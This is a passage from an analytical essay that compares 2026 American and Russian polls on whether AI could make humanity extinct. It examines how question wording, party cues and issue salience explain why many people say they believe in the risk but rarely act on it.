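| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity someday | 63% |
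| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9 to 13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

The pollsters in the last three rows asked different questions, so their figures don't form a trend and don't show that the public panicked in September and calmed down in October. SmarterArticles makes a similar comparison when it treats Politico's 63% as evidence that belief rose after the September warnings.

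Much of the apparent drop from 63% to 33% comes from including people who called the risk "moderate" in the first figure but not the second. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of the people in Politico's poll called destruction "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". The first two answers add up to 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC that the risk was high.

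Quinnipiac asked about concern, which depends on both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. A father who thinks there is a 2% chance AI will kill his children can honestly say he is very concerned. The words "could potentially" also make it easier to agree. Ana, who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, might tell Politico that the risk is moderate and Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Without changing her mind, she might then tell ABC that the risk isn't high and The Argument that extinction isn't likely. She would count as a believer in only two of the four polls.

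The Quinnipiac figure also covers more than one danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In another September poll, of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most did worry about AI acting on its own to harm people. They wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

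ABC asked about extinction in a list with more familiar harms. Of its respondents, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Someone who had just called hacking a high risk might have rated extinction lower by comparison. Ranking extinction below these harms fits what Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought, and it would be sensible if everyone had thought carefully.

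### Whether Trump's remark divided the parties

In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. Politico had found less division a month earlier. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results by how people voted in 2024:

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Trump voters | Harris voters |
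|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% |

The two sides differed mainly over the word "significant". The gap is 9 points when the top two rows are combined, compared with ABC's 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. These gaps don't establish that Trump's supporters took their view from him after he said "hoax" on 14 September.

These two polls can't support that. They used different words for the risk, and one divided people by vote while the other divided them by party. Some Trump voters don't call themselves Republicans. Politico's interviews began the day before Trump spoke and ended the day after, so its poll doesn't cleanly measure opinion before his remark. In ABC's October poll, the parties disagreed even more about whether AI would increase economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a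 high risk. Trump's remark about robots taking over can hardly explain that 30-point gap.

A question repeated in the same words is better evidence. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In spring 2023, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% among 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). YouGov reported that concern had risen again after March 2025.

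Public concern about AI catastrophe fell between 2023 and late 2024, even though AI systems improved a great deal. People may have decided the early warnings were overblown when nothing terrible happened, or the subject may have dropped out of the news, much as the torture of detainees did in Cohen's account.

YouGov's September 2026 article *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while hardly changing among conservatives (45% to 44%). YouGov had published the article by 15 September, so most respondents had probably answered before Trump used the word "hoax".

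Party cues may still have had some influence. Liberals grew more worried, and conservatives might have too if Trump hadn't long been enthusiastic about AI. His enthusiasm may also be part of why some liberals grew worried. There was already a smaller gap between the parties in the spring. In a YouGov survey published around March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, though the question didn't mention AI.

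After the remark, the size of the partisan gap still depended on the question. A CBS poll on 16 to 18 September found that views didn't closely follow party lines. But in an Economist poll that began on 18 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). "The risks of AI" could include lost jobs, polluted rivers or extinction.

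To isolate the effect of Trump's word, a pollster would need to have interviewed the same people before and after 14 September and, ideally, asked whether they had heard him.

### After September

Some repeated poll questions suggest that the September warnings changed opinion less than the headlines implied. At the end of that month, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. Because the question is about daily life, someone could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

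The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in mid-2026. Nearly all the rise came around the time ChatGPT appeared. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults had kept climbing, and links it to jobs.

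No American pollster seems to have repeated any of September's extinction questions in November or December. In an online survey of 1,800 adults in Russia from 3 to 6 November, 59% called fears of AI escaping human control definitely or somewhat justified and 31% called them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

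Russians over 60 were the most likely to call the fears justified, at 68%, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, young people worry more than older people about AI in general. If fear of AI came mainly from something about being young or old, such as having a career ahead or distrusting new gadgets, we would expect the same pattern in both countries. But the comparison is rough, because the American questions are about the speed of development and AI's effect on society.

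### Belief without priority

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the clearest evidence that people can expect AI to cause a catastrophe without treating it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

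By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Another 4% ranked it there without thinking extinction likely, so they must have had some other reason, such as jobs. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27) and about 5% of everybody else (4 out of 73). The published figures are rounded, so these shares could be off by a few points. Still, believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made surprisingly little difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

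Saying these voters "don't care" goes too far. A woman who can't afford her insulin may be quite afraid of AI and still choose healthcare and the cost of living when she can pick only two issues.

Other evidence of low salience is weaker than it looks. SmarterArticles points out that AI wasn't among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, which healthcare topped, but respondents could choose only from the worries Gallup listed. Chapman University included AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time in April 2026. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9% of the 1,221 adults surveyed were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, which ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a world war. Harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh. These are ordinary political and economic fears rather than fear of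 extinction, but the results suggest that AI ranks high when people can rate as many dangers as they like and low when they have to choose two.

Very few people have protested. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, led about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The march isn't evidence that people ignored the September warnings, because it took place more than six months earlier. Some causes also have many supporters but attract few marchers. Still, 17% of American adults is roughly 45 million people, and if they really thought destruction was almost certain and close, some of them would probably protest.

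The November vote is harder to interpret, because people had many reasons to vote for the Democrats, who won control of both chambers of Congress. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party was better on the subject. Voters who wanted to do something about AI catastrophe therefore had no obvious party to choose.

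Critics find people's use of chatbots the most telling detail. SmarterArticles imagines a reader who sees Hubinger's estimate and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

Using a chatbot isn't a sign of disbelief, though. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups worried almost equally about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't just more anxious people. They may have been younger, or may have seen for themselves what AI could do. (In the Chapman survey, weekly users were less afraid than non-users of AI harming politics, so the direction depends on the harm.)

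People can also consistently use AI while wanting the government to restrict it. The danger they warn about would come mostly from systems more powerful than the ones they use now, and one customer's subscription makes almost no difference to whether companies build those systems. ABC found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while half thought it was good for them personally. A person could hold both views without contradiction, as they could about cars.

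### Why people agree and carry on

The residents of Bygdaby knew about global warming but kept it out of their conversations. The polls give little direct evidence that Americans avoid thinking about AI in the same way. Motivated avoidance should make people deny or play down the danger when a stranger brings it up, but in several polls a majority acknowledged it. Some people may agree when asked and change the subject afterwards. No pollster in the surveys above asked whether people skip news about AI because it upsets them, though the question would be easy to add.

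Many of the answers may also be shallow. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that people who had hardly thought about AI might give "pseudo-opinions", views they make up on the spot. This would explain why the share of believers changes so much with the wording, and why those who expected extinction were hardly more likely to make AI a top issue. Careless clicking in an online survey could also help explain why the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, called destruction almost certain, since both groups presumably include careless respondents.

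People can also sincerely believe that AI will destroy humanity without treating it as urgent. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 51% of Americans thought the human race would probably end within the next thousand years. Someone who already expects this can agree that AI will destroy humanity "someday" and see no reason to join a protest now.

The answers do partly reflect people's real views, however. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction more likely within 50 years were also more worried and more in favour of pausing some AI research. Worry was more strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good in general. Rethink Priorities suggested that lost jobs are easier to picture than extinction, and that people may worry more about things they can adapt to.

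Helplessness would produce the same silence in people who do take the danger seriously. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the *Terminator* films and said he didn't know where AI would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He didn't play the danger down, though Witte's model might lead us to expect him to, and he may simply have been right that he couldn't control AI.

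People who can't control a danger themselves can still want someone else to control it. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most people treat aircraft safety this way. They don't inspect the engines or protest at the airport, but they aren't considered to be in denial about crashes.

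This comparison works only if people think the inspectors are doing their job, since passengers who thought nobody was checking the engines would be foolish to board. In March 2026, 74% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought those leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% called the warnings marketing, so some people evidently think the leaders are honest about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it.

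The government may have been doing somewhat more than Trump's words suggested. In November his AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks by AI agents. Someone who thinks a robot takeover is a hoax could still support such reporting, since an attack on a bank is far less serious than a takeover. Reporting attacks also falls well short of the independent standards that most people said they wanted.

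The large majority who want stricter rules can reasonably leave the problem to the government, but that doesn't fully explain why so few press it to act. It seems more likely that their belief is shallow or that they think pressing would be useless than that they want to be reassured, although the polls can't distinguish between the first two explanations. A researcher could partly do so by offering people a prewritten letter to their senator that takes one click to send. If those who say AI will probably destroy humanity send it no more often than those who say it won't, their belief is probably shallow. If they send it much more often, many of them may have been waiting for something to do.
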